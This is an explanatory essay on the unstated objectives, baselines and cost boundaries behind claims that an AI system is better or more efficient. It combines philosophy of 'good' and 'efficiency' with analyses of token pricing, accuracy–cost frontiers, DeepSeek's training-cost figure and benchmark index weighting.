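# Unstated objectives behind claims that an AI system is better or more efficient

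## What does it mean to call an AI system better or more efficient?

Companies, researchers and governments often describe an AI system as better or more efficient than another system, or than the people who did the same work before. Because of such a claim, a hospital may buy the software, an investor may fund the company, or a minister may cut a budget. Often the speaker has left out part of what the comparison depends on. A chatbot can be better than its rival at answering medical questions but worse at admitting ignorance, or cheaper for the firm that runs it but more troublesome for that firm's customers. Nobody can check the claim until someone supplies the missing parts, because it is not yet definite enough to be true or false.

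When people call an AI system better or more efficient, they most easily leave out the objective, which is the purpose they judge the system by, such as correct diagnoses, lower emissions or a smaller payroll. Two people with different objectives can agree on every test result and still disagree about which system is better, without either being mistaken. The problem is much older than AI, and some of the clearest work on it comes from mid-twentieth-century philosophy and the study of government offices.

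### "Better" and its missing noun

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach distinguished two kinds of adjective. He called "red" predicative because "this is a red car" combines two separate claims, that the thing is red and that it is a car. One person could see only that a distant object is red, while a colour-blind friend with sharper sight could see that it is a car. He called adjectives like "big" attributive because they cannot be separated from the noun in this way. If "a big flea" meant "a flea, and also big", then a big flea would be a big animal, since every flea is an animal. Geach held that "good" and "bad" are always attributive, so nobody can establish that something is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car. In his words, "there is only being a good or bad so-and-so", and if a sentence leaves out the noun, the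 hearer has to supply it.

The noun matters because it often implies a purpose. Geach argued that someone who does not know that hygrometers are for measuring humidity does not really know what "good hygrometer" means, but only how to find out. Similarly, anyone who understands the words "chess program" knows that it should win games. "AI system" implies no single purpose, since the same language model may draft contracts, write code and answer customers. The term is close to "thing" and "event", which Geach thought were too empty to supply a standard of goodness without help from the context.

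Geach was writing about "good", and his point does not automatically apply to "better", because comparatives can lose their dependence on a noun. If one flea is a bigger flea than another, it is also a bigger animal, and simply bigger, because all sizes lie on one scale. Goodness has no common scale, so "better" still needs a noun or a stated purpose in its place. The better deer-stalker of two men is not necessarily the better man, and a model that is the better programming assistant is not necessarily the better tutor.

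Once speaker and hearer have settled what a system is for and how to tell whether it has succeeded, whether it does better than another is a question of fact rather than taste. Geach made a similar point about "good" by comparing it with "square of". No single number multiplies every number to give its square, yet the square of any given number is determinate. Nor does calling a system "better" have to commend it. Geach was arguing against Oxford contemporaries who took "good" to be mainly a word of recommendation, and he replied that one can call a man a good burglar without commending him. Likewise, one can call software that writes fraudulent emails better than its predecessor without commending it.

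Geach's theory may not capture every use of "bad", because people sometimes use the word with no noun in mind. A person may think a nuclear missile is a bad thing while granting that it is an excellent missile. This use doesn't help much when a company calls its new model better and says no more, because the company is not usually judging whether the model ought to exist. But the missile example does show that a claim can be complete and true and still leave open whether the objective is worth pursuing.

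### "Efficient" as a ratio

"Efficient" sounds more exact than "better", because it suggests that someone has done a calculation. In its usual modern sense it is a ratio of valued output to counted cost. Suppose a system produces amounts y₁, y₂ and so on of various outputs, and uses up amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of various inputs. Then

efficiency = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …)

where each w is the worth of one unit of an output and each p is the cost of one unit of an input. The objective determines the w's: an output that nobody cares about gets a weight of zero. What appears below the line depends on the measurement boundary, the line between the costs a figure includes and those it leaves out. Change the weights or move the boundary and the ratio changes, with no change in the system.

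Even physical measures of efficiency depend on a judgment of value, as the economist Paul Heyne argued in an article for Econlib, an online economics library. He reasoned that because the physical output of any process equals its physical input, by the basic law of thermodynamics, every process is perfectly efficient in strictly physical terms. An engine wastes energy only from the point of view of someone who wants motion and has no use for the heat. Heyne concluded that terms such as "technical efficiency" are meaningless. That seems too strong, because engineers who compare engines by work done per litre of fuel mean something definite. But they have already decided that work is the output they value, which supports his broader point that "every concept of efficiency has to employ some measure of value". A figure for tokens per watt-hour, where a token is a fragment of text that a model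 reads or writes, involves a similar decision, since it treats every token as equally worth producing. Even when people agree on the output, different measures of computing resources can rank the same models differently.

*The origins and restriction of efficiency in public administration* (Rutgers and van der Meer, 2010) traces the word "efficiency" to Aristotelian ideas about causes, which gave it the broad sense of a moving force. It finds that this sense prevailed well into the twentieth century, before the narrower, technical sense of a ratio displaced it. Traces of the older sense remain in dictionaries. Among the entries compared in *Searching for the Meaning of Efficiency in Contemporary Management Praxis* (Callender and Johnston, 2003), the Oxford English Dictionary defines efficiency as the power to accomplish the purpose intended, while a 1976 Webster's dictionary defines efficient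 operation by comparing actual results with those achievable for the same energy. A buyer who hears that a system is efficient could fairly take it to mean that the system does the job, or that it does the job with little waste.

The American political scientist Dwight Waldo made the case about purposes in *The Administrative State* (1948), a book against what he called the gospel of efficiency in American government. Reformers of the preceding decades had treated efficiency as good in itself. Luther Gulick, a leading writer on administration, stated in 1937 that "the basic 'good' is efficiency" (quoted in Callender and Johnston). He granted that citizen boards and small local governments were highly inefficient and that a democracy might need them anyway, but he classed them as interferences with efficiency, which he still considered the fundamental value of the science of administration.

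Waldo denied that efficiency was a value. In a passage from Quotewise's *Dwight Waldo*, an online collection of his words, he argued that it only prescribes relations among the things people do value. Things are "efficient or inefficient for given purposes", and what is efficient for one purpose may be inefficient for another. On page 203 of the 1948 book, as quoted by Callender and Johnston, he allowed that a descriptive notion of efficiency is useful, "but only within a framework of consciously held values". The publisher's description of Rosenbloom and McCurdy's *Revisiting Waldo's Administrative State* sums up the book with the question "Efficiency for what?" Given that question, the verdict on Gulick's citizen board no longer looks obvious, because the board may be a slow way to approve a road but a quick way to learn what the residents have against it.

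Heyne and Waldo agree that every efficiency ratio depends on values. Heyne is satisfied if prices supply those values, but Waldo wants people to choose them consciously. Waldo's demand is reasonable, because a weight of zero affects the result whether or not anyone chose it.

### The full form of a claim

Together, these arguments imply that a complete claim would take the form "system A beats baseline B on task T, by measure M, under conditions C, counting resources used K, for objective O."

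- A is the system, which is more than the name of a model. It includes the version, the settings and the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, retries and instructions during a test or in use.
- B is the baseline: the system, person or earlier period with which the speaker compares A.
- T is the task, described closely enough for a stranger to pick out instances of it. "Answering billing questions in English" will do; "customer service" probably will not.
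- M is the measure, the quantity that stands for success or cost, such as accuracy, watt-hours or the share of queries that a bot closes.
- C covers the circumstances in which A and B did the task, such as the time limit, the number of attempts and the difficulty of the cases.
- K is the list of costs inside the measurement boundary. A cost that a claim leaves out because someone else, or a later stage of the work, bears it is a shifted cost.
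- O is the objective.

Once all seven are specified, the claim is either true or false, and people with different values can agree on which. The objective determines most of the others. For example, a city that wants lower emissions has to include electricity within the boundary, while one that wants fewer staff may not need to. The objective also determines the functional unit, which is the fixed amount of useful service for which costs are calculated, such as one correctly resolved query.

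The measure and the objective are the easiest of these to confuse, because a good measure follows its objective closely in ordinary cases. An invented example shows how the two can diverge and why correcting the measure may not be enough.

### Two support bots

A firm tries two customer-support bots on 1,000 queries each. A person takes over when a bot fails to close a query, or when it closes one but the customer comes back with the same problem. Each query that reaches a person costs the firm $5.

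| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per query | $0.10 | $0.25 |
| Total fees | $100 | $250 |
| Queries the bot closes | 900 | 800 |
| Closed queries that come back | 300 | 40 |
| Queries the bot really resolves | 600 | 760 |
| Queries a person must settle | 400 | 240 |
| Cost of the people | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Total cost | $2,100 | $1,450 |
| Fees per closed query | 11 cents | 31 cents |

The seller of bot A can say that it costs about a third as much per closed query as bot B. The seller of bot B can say that it cuts the firm's total cost by 31%. Both claims are true, but they appear to contradict each other if each seller shortens theirs to "ours is more efficient".

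Bot B comes out ahead only when the firm counts staff time both for the queries that the bots hand over at once and for those that come back later. Because a closed query is not always a solved problem, the firm might divide the fees by the queries each bot really resolves, but bot A is still cheaper by that measure, at about 17 cents per query against 33 for bot B. Bot A also stays ahead if the firm adds staff time only for the queries handed over at once, with a total of $600 against $1,250 for bot B.

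Those two totals, $600 and $1,250, would also be the firm's actual costs if the dissatisfied customers gave up instead of coming back. The firm would then save money because people had failed to get help, and only the saving would appear in its accounts. Similarly, within the firm, if the head of support pays the bots' fees and another department pays the staff, she saves $150 by choosing bot A while that department spends an extra $800.

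The result also depends on the conditions. If it costs h dollars for a person to settle one query, bot B is cheaper overall when 250 + 240h is less than 100 + 400h, or when h is above about 94 cents. At $5, bot B is comfortably cheaper, but bot A would be cheaper in a firm where h is below that threshold. The choice of baseline can also hide the difference between the bots. Had people answered all 1,000 queries, the firm would have paid $5,000. Bot A saves 58% of that and bot B saves 71%, so the seller of bot A, the more expensive option here, can truthfully advertise a large saving by leaving bot B out of the comparison.

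Total cost is the right figure only for a firm that wants to spend less on support. A firm that mainly wants to spare its customers from writing twice should look at the 300 and the 40. A firm that wants as many people as possible to get an immediate answer, right or wrong, might prefer bot A, though that would be an odd aim.

### Why costs that are easy to count prevail

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg (1982), in *A Note on that Dirty Word "Efficiency"*, offered a reason why the omissions should lean one way rather than another. Efficiency can in principle take in any cost and any benefit, but in practice, he wrote, it "inevitably means measurable efficiency". He drew three consequences. Costs are typically easier to measure than benefits, so efficiency tends to shrink into economy, or spending less. Economic costs are usually easier to measure than social ones, so social costs grow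 while the organisation treats them as externalities, effects on other people that do not enter its accounts. Economic benefits are also easier to measure than social ones, so the pursuit of efficiency pushes an organisation towards an economic morality that "can amount to a social immorality".

The support bots fit this account. The firm can get the fees from an invoice and the number of closed queries from a log. Counting the queries that return is harder, because someone has to match a customer's second message with the first, and the second may come a week later through a different channel. The firm keeps no record of the hour the customer lost. So the seller of bot A need not be dishonest to quote 11 cents per closed query, since that may be the only figure anyone has.

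Heyne took a more favorable view of easily obtained numbers. In the Econlib article, he wrote that money is a broad and useful measure because it lets people compare the evaluations of many different persons. The owner of a corner lot doesn't have to decide whether the town would prefer a restaurant or a florist's shop. She can accept the highest bid, which reflects how much someone is willing to pay to use the land. This argument works when the people who bear the consequences can bid. But a customer stuck in a chat window doesn't bid, and neither does a resident who breathes a power station's exhaust. These are the people Mintzberg had in mind when he wrote about social costs. Mintzberg's "inevitably" looks too strong, because a firm willing to pay for tracking can count returning queries, which makes them as measurable as fees. His argument gives readers reason to expect certain costs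 to be missing from a claim, but they still have to check each case.

### When a short claim is enough

People don't speak in seven-part sentences, and requiring them to would make ordinary conversation impractical. A speaker can leave out the objective and still say something definite in at least two situations.

A claim that one AI system is better than another needs no stated objective if the system is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. Suppose the firm finds a bot C, which charges 10 cents a query, closes 900 queries and has only 40 come back. It matches bot A on price and closures and has fewer returns. It is cheaper than bot B, closes more queries and has no more returns. People who care about different things will still agree that bot C is better. The formula for efficiency shows why. If one system yields at least as much of every output as another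 and uses no more of any input, its ratio is at least as high whatever the weights, as long as none of them is negative.

This defence covers only the measures on somebody's list, and choosing the relevant measures already requires some objectives. Bot C may answer slowly or keep customers' card numbers, and if either of those matters, the agreement disappears. Outright winners become rarer as the list grows. The method also leaves many pairs unranked, including bots A and B, and a system it does not rule out is not necessarily a good choice. For example, if bot C were unavailable and a bot D charged 30 cents, closed 800 queries and had 50 come back, bot B would beat bot D on price and returns and equal it on closures, while no available bot would beat bot A on every measure. Yet bot D would cost the firm $1,550 in all, $550 less than bot A.

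In the other situation, the objective matters but everyone present knows it. Geach allowed for this. "Seggie is good", said of a man, would ordinarily mean that Seggie is a good man, but in the right conversation it could mean that he is a good deer-stalker. Suppose two engineers have spent a week trying to make a program run faster without changing its results. When one says the new version is better, her colleague already knows the task, the measure, the baseline and the purpose, so it would be pedantic to demand that she state them. This is the best defence of short claims, and it covers many public ones too. Specialists often share a conventional measure, and a headline can be brief when the document beneath it gives the details.

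The defence holds only to the extent that people share the context, and they may overestimate how much they do. Callender and Johnston found the word "efficiency" at least seven times in each of six Australian government departments' annual reports for 2000–2001, and none of the six defined it. The education department reported "significant improvement in the efficiency of our support services" without indicating, in the quoted passage, what had improved or by how much. A defender could answer that people who read departmental reports know what such words mean. Callender and Johnston also asked 102 adults studying management to explain the term. Almost a fifth gave no definition or one that matched no known meaning, and the rest were divided among saving time, saving money, the relation of inputs to outputs and the best allocation of resources. They concluded that the word has no generally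 accepted meaning in management. This evidence is modest, because the respondents were students, fewer than half had more than a year's management experience, and the researchers themselves described their sorting of the answers as subjective. It does not show that close colleagues misunderstand one another, but it does make it risky to assume that strangers will fill in an unstated objective in the same way.

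A practical test is to imagine asking the speaker and the hearer separately what the system is better at, what it is better than, and who is worse off as a result. The two engineers would give the same answers. If their company then copies the sentence into a press release, a hospital manager may read "better" as more accurate and an investor may read it as cheaper to run. Because the company can no longer rely on what the engineers knew, it has to decide which of the missing details to print. Disclosure rules address this problem.

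## Why do measures of cost rank the same models differently?

A complete claim includes the resources used. Computers log several kinds of resource use, and a model that ranks well on one measure can rank poorly on another. Engineers and buyers mostly rely on six measures.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers stored in a model | How often the model uses each one, and so how much work an answer takes |
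| Floating-point operations | The additions and multiplications in one answer, or in a whole training run | Time lost waiting for memory or for earlier steps to finish |
| Throughput | Examples or tokens that a machine processes per second | How long any one user waits |
| Latency | The time from a request to its answer | How many requests the machine serves at once |
| Price per token | The provider's charge for each token read or written | How many tokens the job takes |
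| Cost per completed task | All spending on a set of tasks, divided by the number done correctly | Staff time for checking, and damage from the failures |

High throughput doesn't guarantee low latency, because machines often handle requests in batches. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a machine that processes 100 examples together in one second. Its throughput is 100 examples per second, but its latency is one second, because no result is ready sooner. A firm that labels photographs overnight cares about throughput, while someone talking to a voice assistant cares about latency. A phone maker cares about the number of parameters, because the model has to fit in a small memory.

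### Architectures that change places

Dehghani and colleagues, all at Google, criticized researchers' habit of reporting one or two of these measures and calling a model efficient, on the assumption that the measures rise and fall together. To show how this can mislead, they compared three designs on the same 64 chips. The standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. The Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters in every layer. The Switch Transformer has many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a small fraction of them.

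At equal parameter counts, the Universal Transformer gave good quality and the Switch Transformer fell short of the standard design. The ranking reversed at equal numbers of operations or equal speed, where the Switch Transformer did very well. The Universal Transformer shares parameters, which shrinks the stored model, but the computer still does the arithmetic each time it reuses them. The Switch Transformer uses sparse activation, so adding experts increases the parameter count while the work per token stays small and roughly constant. Its gain in speed is smaller than its saving in operations, because routing tokens to experts takes time and breaks up the large batches that chips handle best.

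Parallelism can also change a ranking. Among image-recognition models with similar parameter counts and numbers of operations, Dehghani and colleagues found a 48-layer model clearly preferable to a shallower, wider one. But the wide model was not necessarily worse in milliseconds per image, because layers have to run one after another, while a chip can do much of the work inside a wide layer at the same time.

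They ran one image model with different patch sizes. When it cut each picture into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, it had 86.5 million parameters, needed 78.5 billion operations per image and took 7.17 milliseconds. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, it had slightly more parameters, 95.3 million, but needed 0.93 billion operations and took 0.11 milliseconds. A parameter count can therefore be almost useless for predicting how much computation or time a model needs. The two versions are unlikely to be equally accurate, so these figures don't show which one is better.

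Dehghani and colleagues partly defend the usual practice of relying on one measure of cost. Most of the measures correlate among variants of one model family, so an engineer choosing between the small and large versions of the same design can often look at just one. But a single measure can mislead when the architectures differ, as they do when a company compares a new design with existing ones.

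In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, which reuses parameters by running text through the same layers repeatedly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in a notice beside its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), placed it among the best models for its number of active parameters, those a model uses for each token. Counting only active parameters is fairer to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. But it still understates how much computation a looped model does, because it counts the repeated layers only once, as a plain parameter count did for the Universal Transformer.

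### Fewer operations, slower answers

*The Framework Tax* (Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) traces another part of the disagreement to deep-learning frameworks, the software libraries engineers use to write and run models. The graphics chip does the arithmetic, but the main processor has to dispatch each operation to it. If the operations are small, the chip finishes each one before the next arrives. The running time then depends on how many operations there are, and hardly at all on how much arithmetic they contain.

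The Funnel Transformer shortens the text as it passes through the layers. It matches the accuracy of BERT, an older Google language model, with 42% fewer operations, and it trains 33% faster. Yet Fernandez and colleagues found it slower than BERT at producing answers, because the layers that shorten the text add instructions. In another test, BERT took 13.6 milliseconds to process one short input and 13.4 to process four, and doubling the model's width did not slow it either. On single inputs, BERT ran more slowly on Nvidia's A100 chip than on the older V100, although the A100 has 2.75 times the peak computing rate.

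The framework tax mainly slows small batches. Fernandez and colleagues saw little difference between frameworks above a batch size of 16, though the number of operations still predicted speed poorly because some kinds of operation use memory inefficiently. It isn't clear how much the tax slows current systems. BERT is much smaller than a modern language model, and a bigger model gives the chip more arithmetic per instruction, which should make the overhead matter less. But Fernandez and colleagues expected the problem to grow as chips got faster, because a faster chip spends more of its time idle.

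Most buyers rent a model over the internet and pay by the token, so they measure cost in tokens and dollars rather than operations and milliseconds. The figures for these measures from 2025 and 2026 are also inconsistent.

### A cheaper token and a more expensive task

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculated the cost of a model call as

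C = (I − R − W)p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

where I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens. R and W are the input tokens that the provider reads from or writes to a cache, a store of work already done on earlier text, and each p is the price of that kind of token. A price list gives the p's. It leaves the buyer to find out the rest by running the model.

The mix of token types can affect cost more than the total number of tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down spending by coding agents at the list prices of the Kimi K3 model. With the model set to think only briefly, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the spending, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the spending. At those proportions, halving the price of cached input would cut the bill by about 13%, and halving the price of output would cut it by about 27%.

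Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers bill for these at the output rate, though the customer may never read them. Two models with similar prices per token can write very different amounts of reasoning. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that in the median run with reasoning switched on, these steps accounted for 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. The extra reasoning can be worth the money. On 500 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found much lower error rates for reasoning models, at 10 to 100 times the cost per query and up to ten times the latency.

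A model with lower list prices can cost more per query if it uses more tokens. *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of software that chooses a model for each query, reports an example involving its two cheapest models. Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano both cost 5 cents per million input tokens, and Qwen's output tokens were cheaper, but Qwen cost 29% more per query. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, produced about twice as many tokens from the input, and the model also wrote slightly more, averaging 299 output tokens against 272. All the other models ranked in the same order by cost per query as by list price.

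Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the total cost of running eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. The model with the lower list price usually cost less in total, but in 21.8% of the comparisons between two models it cost more, in the worst case 28 times more. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that their study ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality, so some of the more expensive runs may also have been better.

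A model that uses fewer tokens than another can still cost more per task. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. On Artificial Analysis' coding tests, Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol and scored 7 points higher, but cost $7.09 per task, about 15% more. Astra would have cost 17% less if both models had used the same proportions of cheap and expensive tokens, so the proportions probably differed. On the firm's broader Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol.

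A model can also cost more per task than its predecessor even when one of its prices is lower. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) reports, citing the same testing firm, that Anthropic cut the price of reading cached input by 75% for Claude Fable 5.1, but the model cost 20% more per task than Fable 5.

List prices can still be a useful guide to the cost of a task. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which the programmer Simon Willison highlighted on his weblog, cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. It also cost only about 3 cents per index task, while several models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's tokens cost a fifth of Astra's original price, so list prices would have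 given a fair idea of the saving.

Cost per task also has a weakness, because it depends on which tasks are tested. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* gave a cost of $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1 of the index. The same model, at the same token prices, cost $3.26 per task in the firm's September article, which used different tests. The mix changed again in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. A law firm that only summarises contracts can't expect either figure to match its own cost per task.

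The index also averages over all tasks attempted, including failures. A buyer who needs finished work needs the cost per success, which is total spending divided by the number of successes. The two figures can differ greatly because hard tasks tend to cost more and are solved less often. In one set of software repairs, Srinivasan and Menzies found that an attempt at the hardest problems cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for problems of medium difficulty.

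A complete record of what two systems did may not be enough to show which is cheaper, because cost also depends on how the provider charges. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared agents that kept their earlier reasoning in view with agents that dropped it, starting both from the same 103 points in a task. Dropping the reasoning cost more if the provider reused its stored work on text the model had generated, and less if the provider reused nothing. Both calculations used the same recorded answers. On a different task, a set of research questions, dropping the reasoning appeared to save between 8% and 30%, though the uncertainty ranges included no saving, and it lowered the share of fully correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points.

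### The accuracy–cost frontier

A cheap system may also be worse, so many evaluators now plot accuracy against cost and look for the accuracy–cost frontier, the set of systems for which every more accurate system costs more. Choosing among these systems still requires an objective.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) drew such frontiers for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the cheapest, was on it for seven. Asking a model to reason more did not raise its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

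On a set of scientific data problems, GPT-5 solved 30% and o4-mini solved 27% at about a fifth of the cost. GPT-5 therefore cost about 4.5 times as much per solved problem. Whether o4-mini is the better choice depends on what happens to the roughly 70% of problems that each model failed, and on who has to identify those failures.

The harness can matter as much as the model. On one web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one harness cost $171 to test and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Changing the unit of cost also changed which models were on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 ran eight benchmarks and was on the frontier for one of them when cost was measured in dollars, but for three when it was measured in tokens. Kapoor and colleagues added that prices change quickly, and that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its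 release. A frontier measured in dollars can therefore go out of date even if the models don't change.

Which agents fall on the line of best trade-offs between cost and accuracy also depends on whether one allows for mixtures of agents. Suppose one agent solves 40% of tasks for $10 and another solves 60% for $100. A buyer who sends half the tasks to each will solve 50% for $55 on average. A third agent that solves 48% for $55 does worse than this mixture, though neither of the other two agents alone is both cheaper and more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues allowed for such mixtures and would leave the third agent out. Srinivasan and Menzies, who reanalysed the leaderboard's records in November 2026, would keep it in.

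The study extracted 58,197 records, each covering an agent's attempt at one task, and compared 262 runs on seven benchmarks after discarding incomplete data. The cost-accuracy frontiers contained 35 steps between neighbouring runs, with both cost and measured accuracy rising at each step. In 27 of these steps, the evidence was too weak to show that the more expensive run was really more accurate.

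The test behind this result considers only the tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any such task. The chance that the same agent succeeded on all m of them is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. An agent therefore needs a lead of at least six tasks to pass the usual 5% threshold, even if the other agent never succeeds where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repairs for which the researchers had 48 usable tasks, six tasks amount to 12.5 percentage points. The most accurate run cost $170.78 and led a $34.16 run by 14.6 points, but this lead was not statistically significant, because each agent usually succeeds on some tasks where the other fails and because a study making many comparisons needs a stricter threshold.

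The two agents in an unresolved step may still differ substantially. On the software repairs, the data could rule out a difference of more than 10 points for fewer than 5% of pairs, so the expensive agent may well be worth its price. Small benchmarks explain much of the result. On USACO, a set of 307 programming problems, all four steps passed the test. Neighbours on a frontier are also often close together, particularly if the researchers keep agents that a mixture would beat. A buyer choosing between the two ends may face a much clearer difference.

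Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the leaderboard's costs from the token logs at standard prices, and the published figures differed from theirs by a factor of up to 11.7. In the extreme case, the leaderboard listed $489.29 for a run that came to $41.76, apparently because cached tokens were counted twice in the log. The median ratio, however, was 1.00. For 16 runs of o3, the costs differed fivefold because the leaderboard used OpenAI's old prices and the recalculation used the new ones. The old prices were correct for runs made before the change, but some later runs were also listed at those prices.

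### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Training costs also depend on which expenses are counted. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The hours covered the main training run, an extension to let the model handle longer texts, and a brief final stage of tuning. The report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

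DeepSeek had said what its $5.6 million figure covered, but the confusion grew in January 2025, when the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many people took the figure to be the cost of R1 or even of the whole enterprise. A separate figure for R1 appeared only in September 2025, in material accompanying a paper in *Nature*. It was $294,000, of which $202,000 was for an experimental forerunner, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1 itself. That sum excluded the cost of V3. Together the two figures come to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the earlier research.

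By then the smaller number had already influenced the debate over American export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. Some commentators reasoned that if a Chinese company could match American models for under $6 million, the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to manage with less. Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That was several times the cost of DeepSeek's training run, but far less than the billions that people had been comparing with DeepSeek's figure. He argued that companies spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, so access to chips would matter more than before.

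Amodei took more care to compare like with like than the people he was answering, though he gave no breakdown of his own company's figure. Even a detailed breakdown would not have resolved a problem that Dehghani and colleagues described in 2021. They warned against claiming that one method nearly matches another at a dramatically lower training cost, because nobody may have tried to make the more expensive method cheaper. DeepSeek's figure could not settle the dispute over export controls either. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and Washington banned its sale to China in October 2023, so the V3 run was weak evidence of what a company could do without such chips. The effect of the controls depends on how many chips a company can obtain for its experiments, failed runs and customers, whereas the $5.576 million was the notional rent for one successful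 run.

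## What does a benchmark score leave out?

DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost excited people because its model also scored high on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. Publishing a benchmark result involves choices that each suit some purposes better than others: which tests and harness to use, how long the model may reason, how many attempts it gets, how to combine the results and which results to publish.

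In early September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened with scores of 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Within days, the French trade publication LeMagIT reported in *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d’OpenAI* (2026) that two independent evaluators, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, had found no major advance. Both accounts could be accurate, because the evaluators and OpenAI used different tests.

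### How weights decide a ranking

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … 

where each s is a score out of 100 and the weights add up to one. The weights work as exchange rates. Under the version that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, a coding test called FrontierCode 2.0 has a weight of 15%, so a model gains one index point by scoring 6.7 points higher on it. A model's restraint about guessing has a weight of 5%, so it takes a fall of 20 percentage points in the guessing rate to earn the same index point. A reader who uses the index accepts that trade, usually without knowing it.

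The trade mattered in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It also came second in factual accuracy. Yet Artificial Analysis found that at maximum effort it guessed instead of declining on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Because restraint had a weight of only 5%, the guessing lowered its score by just under 3 points out of a possible 100, to about 62. A rival with 60 points that guessed on only 20% of such questions would move ahead if Artificial Analysis raised the weight on restraint to 10% and shrank the others in proportion.

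The index penalizes guessing. Suppose a model can only guess at half the factual questions, and one guess in ten is right. If it guesses every time, it gains half an index point for accuracy but loses 5 for lack of restraint. On a test that counts only right answers, the same guesses would not lower its score. A programmer who can run the code and see whether it works may find the index's penalty too high, but a pharmacist looking up a dose would surely find it too low.

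Changing the tests can also raise a model's ranking. According to a summary that Willison quoted, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6 Astra at its release alongside OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind Claude Fable 5.1. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test on which the best models no longer differed much and added two tests of office work. Astra was then second, 4 points above Sol. By 9 September, the firm had introduced a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and replaced a banking test with one covering more kinds of business software. Astra was then level with Fable at the top and 6 points above Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The new Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index, so Astra's 7.1-point lead over Fable on that test was worth 0.7 of an index point.

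Artificial Analysis defended each change by saying it brought the index closer to real work and made it harder to game. The firm had also held back updates during several big launches to keep the index stable. This defence seems good. One of the new tests favoured Anthropic's models, but keeping a test that no longer separated the leading models would also have been a choice. Still, a claim to be "number one" needs a date and a version number. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the scores, stores the date of each batch for this reason.

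Another index may have a different objective. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first but call it bad at software engineering. They test the fields where they expect the most capable models to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leave out government and real estate. That may suit an investor, but a city's housing department would learn little from it and might do better to ignore composite indices and look for the one test that resembles its own work. In October, six different models each led at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index.

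### The harness and the effort setting

The same model can get different scores on the same test, depending on the software that runs it. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in its general index and 56% when it ran the model inside Codex, OpenAI's own coding program. Running every model in the same software helps someone compare the models, but someone choosing a coding product to buy would rather know how each model does in the software its maker sells with it.

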